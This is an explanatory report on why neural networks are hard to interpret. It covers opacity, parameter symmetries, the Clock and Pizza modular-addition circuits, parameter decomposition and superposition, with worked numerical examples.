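# Why neural networks are hard to interpret, and how this relates to their ability to adapt

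## What a neural network stores and what "black box" means

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output, such as the label "cat" or a credit decision, by doing a large amount of simple arithmetic. Researchers built the first ones in the early 1950s (*Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, Scientific American, 2016), and networks now classify images, write text and steer cars. Programmers write a procedure that adjusts the network's numbers until its answers on a set of examples are mostly right, rather than writing the steps by which it reaches an answer. Whatever the network learns from the examples is stored in those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, says that people specify how the models learn but not what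 they learn.

People find it hard to work out from a trained network's numbers why it gives a particular answer. They can still change its behaviour by training it again on new examples. Whether a network could be easier to interpret and still be this easy to adjust is a difficult question.

### Neurons, weights and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. The name comes from biology, but the thing itself is a formula. For a neuron with two inputs, x1 and x2, it is:

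output = f(w1x1 + w2x2 + b)

The neuron multiplies each input by a weight (w1 or w2), a number that sets how strongly that input counts. It adds up the products, then adds the bias (b), a number that shifts the point at which the neuron responds. Finally, it applies a simple function, f, to the total. A common choice is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The function must be nonlinear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line, because a chain of weighted sums of any length is equivalent to a single weighted sum.

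Suppose x1 is a loan applicant's monthly income and x2 is their monthly debt payments, both in thousands of dollars, with w1 = 0.5, w2 = −1 and b = 0.5. For someone who earns $2,000 and pays $1,000, the total is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. For someone who earns $1,000 and pays $2,000, the total is 0.5 − 2 + 0.5 = −1, which ReLU changes to 0.

A layer is a row of neurons that take the same inputs. Their outputs become the inputs of the next layer, and the last layer gives the network's answer. The network's weights and biases are its parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. An activation is the value that a neuron takes for one particular input. In the example, 0.5, −1 and 0.5 are parameters, the same for every applicant, while the outputs 0.5 and 0 are activations, one for each applicant. The file of a trained network contains the parameters, but the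 activations exist only while the network is running on an input.

Training usually starts from random parameters. The procedure takes an example with a known right answer, runs the network and measures the error. For each parameter it then works out a slope: how much the error would rise or fall if that parameter went up slightly. The full list of slopes is the gradient, and the method, gradient descent, moves every parameter a little way downhill:

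new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that keeps the steps short. In a network with many layers, an algorithm called backpropagation finds all the slopes by working backwards from the output.

Suppose the first applicant above repaid the loan, so the correct output for "repaid" is 1. The neuron's output was 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. The slopes are −2 for w1, −1 for w2 and −1 for b. With a learning rate of 0.05, w1 goes from 0.5 to 0.6, w2 from −1 to −0.95 and b from 0.5 to 0.55. The output for the same applicant is now 0.8 and the error is 0.04. One person's loan changed all three numbers, and they changed only because this reduced the error. Training repeats this over many examples, so the final value of a weight is its random starting value plus the sum of many such adjustments, some of which cancel out.

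Developers choose the kind of system, the learning algorithm and the data, as Zednik (2019) notes in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. They do not typically choose the final parameter values, so they do not wholly decide how the system solves the problem. Zednik considers this a great advantage as well as a drawback, since training can produce subtle solutions that programmers would be unlikely to think of by hand.

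### A loan rule and a network that makes the same decision

Here is a rule that a bank employee might write by hand:

- Maximum debt share = 0.40
- Refuse the loan if monthly debt payments exceed maximum debt share × monthly income.

Every quantity in the bank's rule has a name. A reader can check the multiplication separately from the comparison, or lower the threshold from 0.40 to 0.35 and know exactly which additional applicants the bank will reject. Someone also chose 0.40 for a reason, perhaps because defaults had risen steeply above that level in earlier years, and a reader who doubts the figure can ask that person about it.

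A very small network can make the same decision. It has two ReLU neurons, A and B, and a third neuron that subtracts one from the other:

- A = ReLU(1.0 × income + 0.5 × debt payments)
- B = ReLU(0.6 × income + 1.5 × debt payments)
- Output = A − B. Refuse the loan if the output is below zero.

For the applicant who earns 2,000 and pays 1,000, A is 2.5 and B is 2.7, so the output is −0.2 and the bank refuses. With an income of 3,000 and the same debt payments, A is 3.5 and B is 3.3, so the bank lends. The rule and the network agree on every possible applicant, because A − B always equals 0.4 × income − debt payments. But the number 0.40 appears nowhere in the network except as the difference between two weights in two different neurons. Neuron A computes income plus half of debt payments, a quantity that bankers have no name or use for.

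This example is easier to understand than a real network because its inputs are labeled, its numbers are round, and one line of school algebra recovers the threshold. A network with 20 inputs, two layers of 50 neurons and one output is still tiny, but it has 3,651 parameters. ReLU sets different neurons to zero for different applicants, so the weights that matter change from case to case. Zednik points out that even someone who knows every parameter value can hardly understand or predict what happens to a given input, because the parameters interact nonlinearly. There is also no programmer who chose the weights and could explain them. If the bank trained the network on past repayments, the network may contain nothing that corresponds to a debt threshold.

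If an applicant asks why they were refused, a bank using the rule can answer that debt payments take 50% of their income and that the limit is 40%. With the network, the bank may have only the output. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) argues that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" is a reason but not an explanation, because it doesn't tell the applicant how the refusal came about or give them anything to act on. The machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani pointed out to Scientific American that in many countries the bank legally has to tell the applicant more than that.

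### Kinds of black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they do not understand. People apply the phrase to different situations, and the sociologist Jenna Burrell separated three of them in "How the machine thinks" (2016), a distinction that Besold and Uckelman restate. A company or a state may keep a system secret. An outsider may lack the technical training to read code. Or the machine's mathematical optimisation over a very large number of dimensions may not match the scale and style of human reasoning.

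Publishing a network's parameters removes the secrecy, and hiring an expert can make up for a lack of training, but neither reduces the mismatch. Even if the bank published all 3,651 parameters and every reader had a degree in computer science, they would still not know why the network refused a given applicant. The rest of this report discusses only this mismatch.

Thomas Fel, who studies vision models at Harvard's Kempner Institute, thinks "black box" is the wrong term for a neural network. In Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, he calls it a "glass box" because all the weights are visible, but "we just don't know what it means yet". Not everyone shares the hope implied by "yet". *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) makes much the same point in philosophical terms. It accepts that a trained network is fully transparent as mathematics, but argues that the mathematical expression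 generally lacks an interpretation, in terms of the thing it models, that would let a person understand how the parts contribute to the output.

In one early case, the mismatch was the only one of the three obstacles present. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a network to steer a Humvee by letting it record his own driving. When the vehicle came to a bridge, it swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. He had programmed the system himself, so neither secrecy nor a lack of skill kept him from understanding it. Even so, according to Scientific American, he found the cause only after extensively testing the network's responses to different images. It had been using the grass at the roadside to determine the road's direction, and the bridge's appearance disrupted this. Pomerleau now calls that network "a poor man's version" of later ones.

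Neural networks are opaque partly because of their size. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that people who could understand a system in principle may fail in practice because it has too many nodes and weights to examine fully. The paper also attributes opacity to learning itself, because a learning system sets part of its own program, and people may not know which elements of the result came from them and which came from the training data. More time to examine the system would help with its size, but would not supply the reasons for the parts it set itself.

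*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) adapts Burrell's scheme and adds a distinction between inscrutable and nonintuitive models. A model is inscrutable if people can inspect it and still not understand it. It is nonintuitive if people understand it but can't make sense of the statistical relationship it relies on. For example, a one-line rule that rejects everyone who fills in a form in capital letters is easy to read, but a rejected applicant would still not see why capital letters should matter. This section is concerned with inscrutability, but overcoming it would not make a model intuitive or show that its decisions are justified.

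### What it would mean to understand a network

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and asked that anyone making this claim define the term. He described three ways a model can be transparent.

Simulatability means that a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in reasonable time. This is easy for the three-neuron loan network, but the one with 3,651 parameters needs 3,550 multiplications per applicant, which would take about ten hours with a pocket calculator at ten seconds each. Lipton points out that simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type, so a deep decision tree or a linear formula with thousands of terms can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

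Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The hand-written rule has this property. The three-neuron network does not, although anyone can run it in their head, so a model can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. Simpler models can also lack this property. Lipton notes that in a linear formula that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age or weak immunity.

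Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution. They have no comparable guarantee for deep networks, and Lipton wrote that researchers do not understand how the optimisation methods work. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) finds nothing mysterious about training, which students program for themselves in a first course, and locates the opacity in the finished network. The two views are mostly compatible, because each step of training is as plain as the arithmetic above, but it is much less clear why millions of such steps arrive at parameters that work, and why at these ones. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this "learning opacity" and stresses that full access to the learning mechanism does not remove it.

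Lipton's terms are still in use, though not always with his meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies "algorithmic transparency" to the path from input to output, which must be open to scrutiny, rather than to training. Read loosely, that definition would cover any network with published parameters.

Philosophers have a broader notion. Paul Humphreys, whom Zednik quotes, called a system opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. Zednik takes these to be the elements one can cite to explain what the system does. The opacity is essential if the person could not come to know those elements, given limits of time, money and computing power.

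On this account, whether a system is opaque to someone depends on what that person needs to know about it. A bank teller needs to know what to type in and which output to pass on, while an engineer repairing the network needs to know what happens in between. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes how Humphreys later extended the idea to neural networks as "representational opacity". He and Rafael Alvarado observed that learned representations can have features that match no familiar concept in language, and asked whether some might be permanently unknowable.

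One objection is that we don't hold people to the same standard. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, told Scientific American that everyone trusts their own brain with no idea how it works. Lipton agrees that humans have none of his three kinds of transparency, and adds that people may make decisions through one process and explain them through another. That is a fair reason not to treat a loan officer's explanation as the ideal, but it doesn't make it any easier to repair a network that swerves at a bridge.

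From here on, "interpretable" means decomposable in Lipton's sense, so people can give a system's parts a meaning and follow how those parts produce the output. The parts need not be single weights or neurons, since a network may represent features that overlap across many neurons. Any large network is too big to be simulatable, and whether people understand the training procedure is a separate question.

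## Why a single weight has no meaning of its own

A single weight in a neural network has no meaning that a reader could look up, unlike the 0.40 in the bank's rule. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons (neurons between the inputs and the output) is large enough to show why.

### Two sets of numbers for one function

Take the lamp on a staircase, with one switch downstairs and one upstairs. The lamp is lit when exactly one of the two switches is on. Write 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and call the switches x1 and x2. Network A computes the state of the lamp, y, like this:

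- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2h2

The hidden neuron h1 counts the switches that are on. The other hidden neuron, h2, stays at zero until both switches are on. The output neuron then subtracts twice the value of h2 from h1, which brings the output back to zero.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
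| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Now take network B:

- h1 = ReLU(5x1 + 5x2)
- h2 = ReLU(0.1x1 + 0.1x2 − 0.1)
- y = 0.2h1 − 20h2

Every weight differs between A and B, and so does the only nonzero bias. With both switches on, h1 is 10 and h2 is 0.1, so y is 2 − 2 = 0, as before. A and B give the same output for every pair of inputs, including fractions and negative numbers.

The reason is that ReLU passes positive factors straight through: ReLU(5z) is always 5 × ReLU(z). So anyone can multiply all the incoming weights and the bias of a ReLU neuron by a positive number a, divide its outgoing weights by a, and leave the network's output exactly as it was. Network B is network A with a = 5 for h1 and a = 0.1 for h2. It is like keeping one column of an account in cents and dividing by 100 when adding up the total. Each hidden neuron can have its own unit, and nothing in the file records which unit it is.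 (A negative a would not work, because the neuron would then respond where it used to be silent.)

Judging a weight by its size can be misleading. The outgoing weight of h2 is twice as large as that of h1 in network A and 100 times as large in network B, but each neuron has the same effect on the output in both networks.

The order of the neurons is arbitrary too. If h1 and h2 swap places along with their weights, the output stays the same. A layer of n hidden neurons has n! such arrangements (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1), or 3,628,800 for ten neurons. For the network in the previous section, with two layers of 50, the number of arrangements has 129 digits. "The third neuron in the second layer" is therefore only a position in a file, and there is no reason to expect the neurons in that position to do the same job in two networks that started from different random numbers.

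Rescaling preserves the sign of each weight and the product of the weights along a path. From x1 through h2 to y, that product is 1 × −2 = −2 in A and 0.1 × −20 = −2 in B. In both networks, h2 begins to respond when x1 + x2 passes 1. The product and the threshold each depend on several parameters together, and they carry the information that a single weight lacks.

Rescaling and reordering are the easier part of the problem. If people agree to rescale every hidden neuron until the squares of its incoming weights add up to 1, and then to sort the neurons by some rule, A and B become identical. Many training procedures also use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which would favour A over B because the squared weights add up to 9 in A and about 450 in B. The penalty is the same whatever the order of the neurons. Rescaling is exact for ReLU but not for every function that developers use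 in its place, while reordering works for all of them.

### The same answers by another method

Network C also has two hidden neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y = h1 + h2

Here h1 responds when the first switch is further on than the second, h2 responds in the opposite case, and y is the size of the difference. Network A counts and network C compares. On the four cases they agree, but suppose someone replaces the switches with dimmers and sets both halfway:

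| x1 | x2 | Output of A | Output of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

When both switches are half on, A adds the two halves into one whole switch and the lamp is fully lit, while C leaves the lamp dark because the switches are equal. No rescaling or reordering could turn A into C, since those changes never alter an output.

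The weight from x1 to h1 is 1 in both A and C, but it helps compute a count in A and a comparison in C. A reader can tell which only by looking at the weight from x2. In B, the weight from x1 to h1 is 5, but it does the same job as the 1 in A. Comparing the values of two weights therefore doesn't show whether they play the same part.

If the four cases are the training data, both A and C have an error of zero and all the slopes are zero, so gradient descent stops at whichever it reaches first, which may depend on the random starting values. The data don't specify what two half-open dimmers should do, and the difference between A and C shows only on inputs unlike the training examples. The training data for Pomerleau's Humvee left the same ambiguity, because following the grass and following the road gave the same steering on every road in it.

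A, B and C are toy networks built by hand to make a point, but researchers have since analyzed small networks produced by ordinary training and found the same things.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to do modular addition. This is arithmetic on a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. The network had one layer of attention, which moves information from one position in the input to another, followed by 512 ReLU neurons.

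Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but nearly all the others wrong. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking, and Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned by the end of it.

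The network's first table of weights, the embedding, turns each of the 113 numbers into a list of 128 values, 14,464 in all. Nobody could work out the network's method from a single entry. The researchers applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a series of values as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had any noticeable strength in the embedding, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

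From there they worked out the whole method. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113.

1. The embedding places each input at an angle on a circle, by giving it the values cos(wa) and sin(wa), and likewise for b.
2. The attention and ReLU layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using rules from school trigonometry such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The last weights give every candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). This has its highest value, 1, when c is the correct sum.
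4. The network adds up the scores for the five frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total.

One frequency would not be enough to separate the correct answer from the wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, which scores 1. But the same wrong answer scores −0.990 at frequency 35 and −0.418 at frequency 52. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

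Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation in several ways, because the network might not rely on the waves found in its weights. A weighted sum of the cosines in step 3 reproduced 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing these neurons with their formulas did not change accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network clearly worse, while removing everything except those five cut the error by 70%. These interventions are much stronger evidence than the pattern in the weights, because they change the network and check that it behaves as the explanation predicts.

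The researchers also followed the network through training. Between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, its errors hardly changed on either the training pairs or the others. But the later in this period they removed the five frequencies from its scores, the worse it did on the training pairs. The network was beginning to calculate answers it had at first recalled from memory. Without the removal, its answers on the training pairs stayed right throughout, much as if network A had slowly become network C.

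Researchers can therefore recover a method from parameters that mean nothing individually. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work, that their measures fit only this task, and that larger models use more and larger circuits for harder problems. Their work was also easier because mathematicians have long known which waves suit addition on a circle.

Earlier results had suggested that networks multiply modulo a prime by a messier method than they add, because the Fourier transform showed strength at many frequencies rather than a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the choice of transform. Every nonzero number modulo a prime can be written as a power of a single base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, add their exponents, 2 and 3.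 The fifth power in the list is 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Under the transform that suits these exponents, the embedding of a one-layer transformer was sparse, as it is for addition, and the neurons fell into clear groups by frequency. The network had turned multiplication into addition. Its weights were just as orderly, but researchers had been analysing them in the wrong coordinates. Nobody knows in advance which coordinates are right for a task like writing a letter.

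### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks trained on modular addition always learn the Clock, their name for the method that Nanda and colleagues found. They trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which gave both inputs the same fixed weight whatever they were. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and learned to add perfectly, but the one with constant attention used a different method, which the researchers named the Pizza.

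The Pizza method adds two numbers on a circle by using the midpoint between them. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies on the line through 2 and 8. The midpoint between 12 and 4 lies on the same line, a little nearer the centre, and if both inputs are 8, the midpoint is 8 itself, which is also on that line. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to compute which line is closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

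The method works poorly when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint between 12 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 1 and 7, even though the sums differ. On a clock with 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The trained network compensated by using several circles, in which different pairs are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, it was right 32.8% of the time, and with three it was right 91.4% of the time. The Clock network got everything right with three.

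The two methods also score candidates differently. The Clock gives candidate c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The Pizza multiplies this by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. On single circles of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues also tested how small changes to each input affect a network's scores. The Pizza method starts by averaging the inputs, so the same change to either one has the same effect on a score. The Clock method multiplies the inputs together, so the effects generally differ. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, they measured 99.37% for the network with constant attention and 33.36% for the ordinary one.

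"The Clock and the Pizza" also reports on many networks trained with attention set somewhere between constant and ordinary. Networks with weak attention mostly used the Pizza method and those with strong attention mostly used the Clock, and the change from one to the other was fairly sharp. In wider networks, it came at a higher attention setting. Some networks seemed to combine the two methods, using different circles for each.

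In these results, a network's answers reveal little about its method. Networks A and C at least gave different answers for the dimmers, but a Pizza network and a Clock network can both be right on all 3,481 possible pairs on a 59-hour clock. The two methods also don't cover everything that training produced. By the researchers' strict measure, only about a third of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

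McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of one more abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem says that a number can be identified by its remainders. Between 0 and 11, for instance, only 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. In a similar way, different neurons in a network could respond to different sets of numbers, and the network could choose the answer that lies in the sets of all the active neurons. A prime such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so the sets in these networks are approximate. Each contains numbers that are close together when one goes round the circle in steps of a certain length.

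McCracken and colleagues proved that neurons following a wave respond only on such sets or on combinations of them, and they checked the account on transformers and plain networks with one to four layers. The account also explains why networks need so few frequencies, since the number grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and reject the claim that the two kinds of attention lead to distinct circuits. They studied all the neurons in each representation as a group, across hundreds of circuits, and found equivalent shapes.

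Both sides can be right about what they measured. Even if a more general description covers both networks, they still differ in the nudging test, at 99% versus 33%. McCracken and colleagues compare the situation to two programmers writing the same search procedure with different data structures. Whether that counts as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail is needed. The shared description may be enough to understand how networks add in general, but predicting which sums will fail after damage to one circle requires knowing whether the network is a Clock or a Pizza.

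The similarities between networks do seem to lie well above the level of individual weights. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. That is hard to reconcile with the many non-circular networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, unless their training settings or strict cut-off explain the difference. Nobody in this debate claims that two networks match weight by weight.

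### Splitting the parameters into readable pieces

If single weights are the wrong unit, the parameters may contain a better one. Research on parameter decomposition tries to find it automatically, without the advance knowledge of the task that Nanda and colleagues had.

The three lamp networks show the idea. Each has four weights between its inputs and its hidden neurons, and in each case one can replace the four numbers with a single piece that reads one quantity from the inputs and writes it, in certain amounts, to the hidden neurons:

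| | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights into h1 | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 1, −1 |
| Weights into h2 | 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.1 | −1, 1 |
| Quantity the piece reads | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 |
| Amounts it writes to h1 and h2 | 1, 1 | 5, 0.1 | 1, −1 |

Seen this way, A and B are related and C is different, which we could not have learned from any single weight. Mathematicians call such a piece a rank-one matrix. A large table of weights is the sum of many of these pieces, but there are endless ways to split it, just as 5 is 2 + 3 and also 1 + 4. A decomposition method therefore needs a reason to prefer one split to another.

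In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) look for pieces of a network's parameters such that only a few pieces matter for any given input. Their earlier method was impractical because it needed too much computation and was sensitive to its settings. The new method recovered known mechanisms in toy models more accurately, but according to the paper's announcement, the models it was tried on were only slightly larger and more complex than before.

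A year later, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a successor method to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The work comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of networks. Goodfire argues that reading a model's activations doesn't immediately explain the computations that produced them, and that explaining those computations requires understanding the parameters.

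The method sets four conditions. The pieces have to add up to the original parameters, each piece should be simple, and as few as possible should matter for any one input. Switching off any combination of the other pieces, fully or partly, should not change the output.

That last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel out. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one alone would change it, so a test that only removed both would wrongly suggest that neither matters. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the procedure tries random ones and also searches for those that damage the output most. A second neural network estimates how important each piece is at each position in a text, and it is trained together with the pieces.

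Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 pieces in the model's 24 weight tables, excluding the embedding. They allowed more pieces than the tables have rows and columns because a network may represent overlapping features. Only about 10,000 pieces were used, and on average 205 mattered at any one position.

Many of the pieces have a recognisable role. In one attention layer, one piece responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but", and a third to words that come before forms of "to be", such as "there" in "there is". The researchers also found a pair of pieces that together direct attention to the most recent words. This pair is spread over several attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. When the researchers removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent words collapsed in all the heads that had shown it strongly. Someone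 studying one head at a time would have seen only part of the mechanism.

The method might invent these pieces rather than find them. One check was to vary the maximum number of pieces from half to four times the original limit. The method still used between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas competing methods, which imitate a layer's activations, used nearly all they were allowed. This suggests that the number of pieces reflects something about the model, though it can't show that each piece is a real unit of the model's computation.

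The decomposition is also far from a complete account of the model. The original model has a prediction error of 2.71 (on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better). With all the pieces switched on, the error is 2.72, but that only shows that the pieces add up to nearly the right parameters. With only the pieces that had any estimated importance, the error is 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 11.8% of its training. The explanation leaves out most of what the model learned in the other 88%.

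The condition about switching pieces off also holds only up to a point. When the search for damaging combinations ran for 20 steps, the output differed from the original by 0.83, on a measure where zero means no change. After 160 steps, it differed by 25. The researchers say the decomposition is not robust to a search that long, but they also argue that complete robustness would not be desirable.

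*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers outside Goodfire, proposes a useful scale for results like these. Claims that some property is present in a network are at the bottom. Explanations of what the network computes are at the top, and they require intervening on the network and measuring how its behaviour changes. The pair of pieces that looks at recent words comes fairly close to the top. A piece known only to respond to conjunctions is lower, because its response doesn't show what the rest of the network does with it.

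All this requires access to every parameter, a large supply of text to run through the model, a second network to train, and people or another language model to describe the pieces. It also assumes, as Bushnaq and colleagues state, that the model has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. In a post from May 2026, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the developers call the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". This is a forecast, since those models have billions of parameters and the largest model in the published results has 67 million.

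Even in the small model, a piece doesn't always have a single meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some pieces took part in two unrelated computations, one when the quantity they read was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

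## How concepts are spread over many neurons

A single weight has no meaning of its own, but a neuron might. If every neuron stood for one concept, such as "dog" or "unpaid debt", someone could label the neurons one by one and follow the labels through the network. For years, many researchers thought trained networks did not work this way. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped establish that view argued that it was largely wrong.

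### Distributed representation

Suppose a network has to store facts about animals. The simplest arrangement is to give each animal its own neuron. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described an alternative called distributed representation, in which the network represents each animal as a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in the patterns of many animals.

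The advantage of spreading concepts over many neurons is that similar concepts can share neurons, so what the network learns about one carries over to the others. In an example from Hinton and his co-authors, someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas like them too.

A few neurons are enough to reproduce this. Suppose a chimpanzee activates neurons 1, 2 and 3, a gorilla activates 2, 3 and 4, and a robin activates 5, 6 and 7. An output neuron for "likes onions" takes a weighted sum of all seven, and its weights start at zero. One step of gradient descent on the chimpanzee, with a correct answer of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, raises the weights from neurons 1, 2 and 3 to 0.2 each. The output is now 0.6 for the chimpanzee and still 0 for the robin. It is 0.4 for the gorilla, although no example mentioned gorillas, because the two apes share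 two neurons. If each animal had its own neuron, the gorilla's output would have stayed at 0.

The drawback is that neuron 2 no longer represents a single animal. A reader could still label it "apes", because the animals that share it are similar in a way we have a word for. But nothing in the training procedure requires that similarity to have a name.

Patterns of neurons can also represent more concepts than single neurons can. Ten neurons that are either on or off can represent ten animals if each animal has its own neuron, but they can form 1,024 different patterns. However, two patterns present at the same time combine, and the next layer may be unable to tell which two they were.

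### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others studied its neurons one at a time and published their results in 2020. Some neurons had an obvious role, such as detecting curves, but others did not. The best-known of the others is unit 4e:55, neuron 55 in layer 4e, which responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an introduction for general readers, also lists cat legs.

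Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated things. When 4e:55 is active, they can't tell from that neuron alone whether the picture contains a cat or a car. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

In 2023, a team at OpenAI that included Cammarata used GPT-4 instead of human readers to try to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model from 2019. For each neuron, GPT-4 was given passages of text marked with the neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. Using only that explanation, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages. The team scored each explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect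 match.

An explanation that scores 0.7 accounts for about half of the variation in a neuron's activations. Only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) had an explanation that scored above 0.7 when the test passages included those that activated the neuron most strongly. On randomly chosen passages, only 732 did.

The other 98% were not necessarily polysemantic. A neuron with one meaning would also have failed if GPT-4 had missed the right explanation, guessed badly from a good one, or needed more than a few words to describe the concept. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of the difficulty to methods that explain a neuron in a single pass, which struggle when it responds to several concepts. It proposes using a team of AI agents instead, but still describes polysemanticity as widespread in large language models.

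### Superposition

Olah's group looked for a reason why training would produce such neurons, and superposition became the most influential explanation. In this account, a network needs to represent more features than it has dimensions, or separate values to store them in. It therefore represents each feature as a direction, which is a set of values in fixed proportion across the neurons, and these directions overlap. Features don't interfere with each other if their directions are at right angles, but a two-dimensional space has room for only two such directions.

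Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a very small network. It takes a list of n features, x, squeezes it into m values, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

- h = Wx
- x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), which is the same as ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns, and each column is the direction of one feature. The hidden values, h, are the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each feature's direction. The bias and ReLU then reduce the errors in these measurements.

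Training minimises the squared error, with a separate importance I for each feature:

L = Σ I × (x − x′)², summed over all features and all inputs

What the network learns depends on each feature's importance and sparsity. Importance determines how heavily training penalizes errors on the feature. Sparsity is the share of inputs in which the feature is absent. Few sentences are about onions, for example, and most features of language are likewise absent most of the time.

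In their first experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and five dimensions. Each feature was 70% as important as the one before it, so the twentieth was about a thousandth as important as the first. When the features were nearly always present, the network with ReLU represented the five most important ones at right angles and did not represent the rest. As the researchers made the features sparser, it represented more of them, and in the sparsest cases all 20 overlapped. A network without ReLU represents only the top five, at right angles, at any level of sparsity. The results were similar with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

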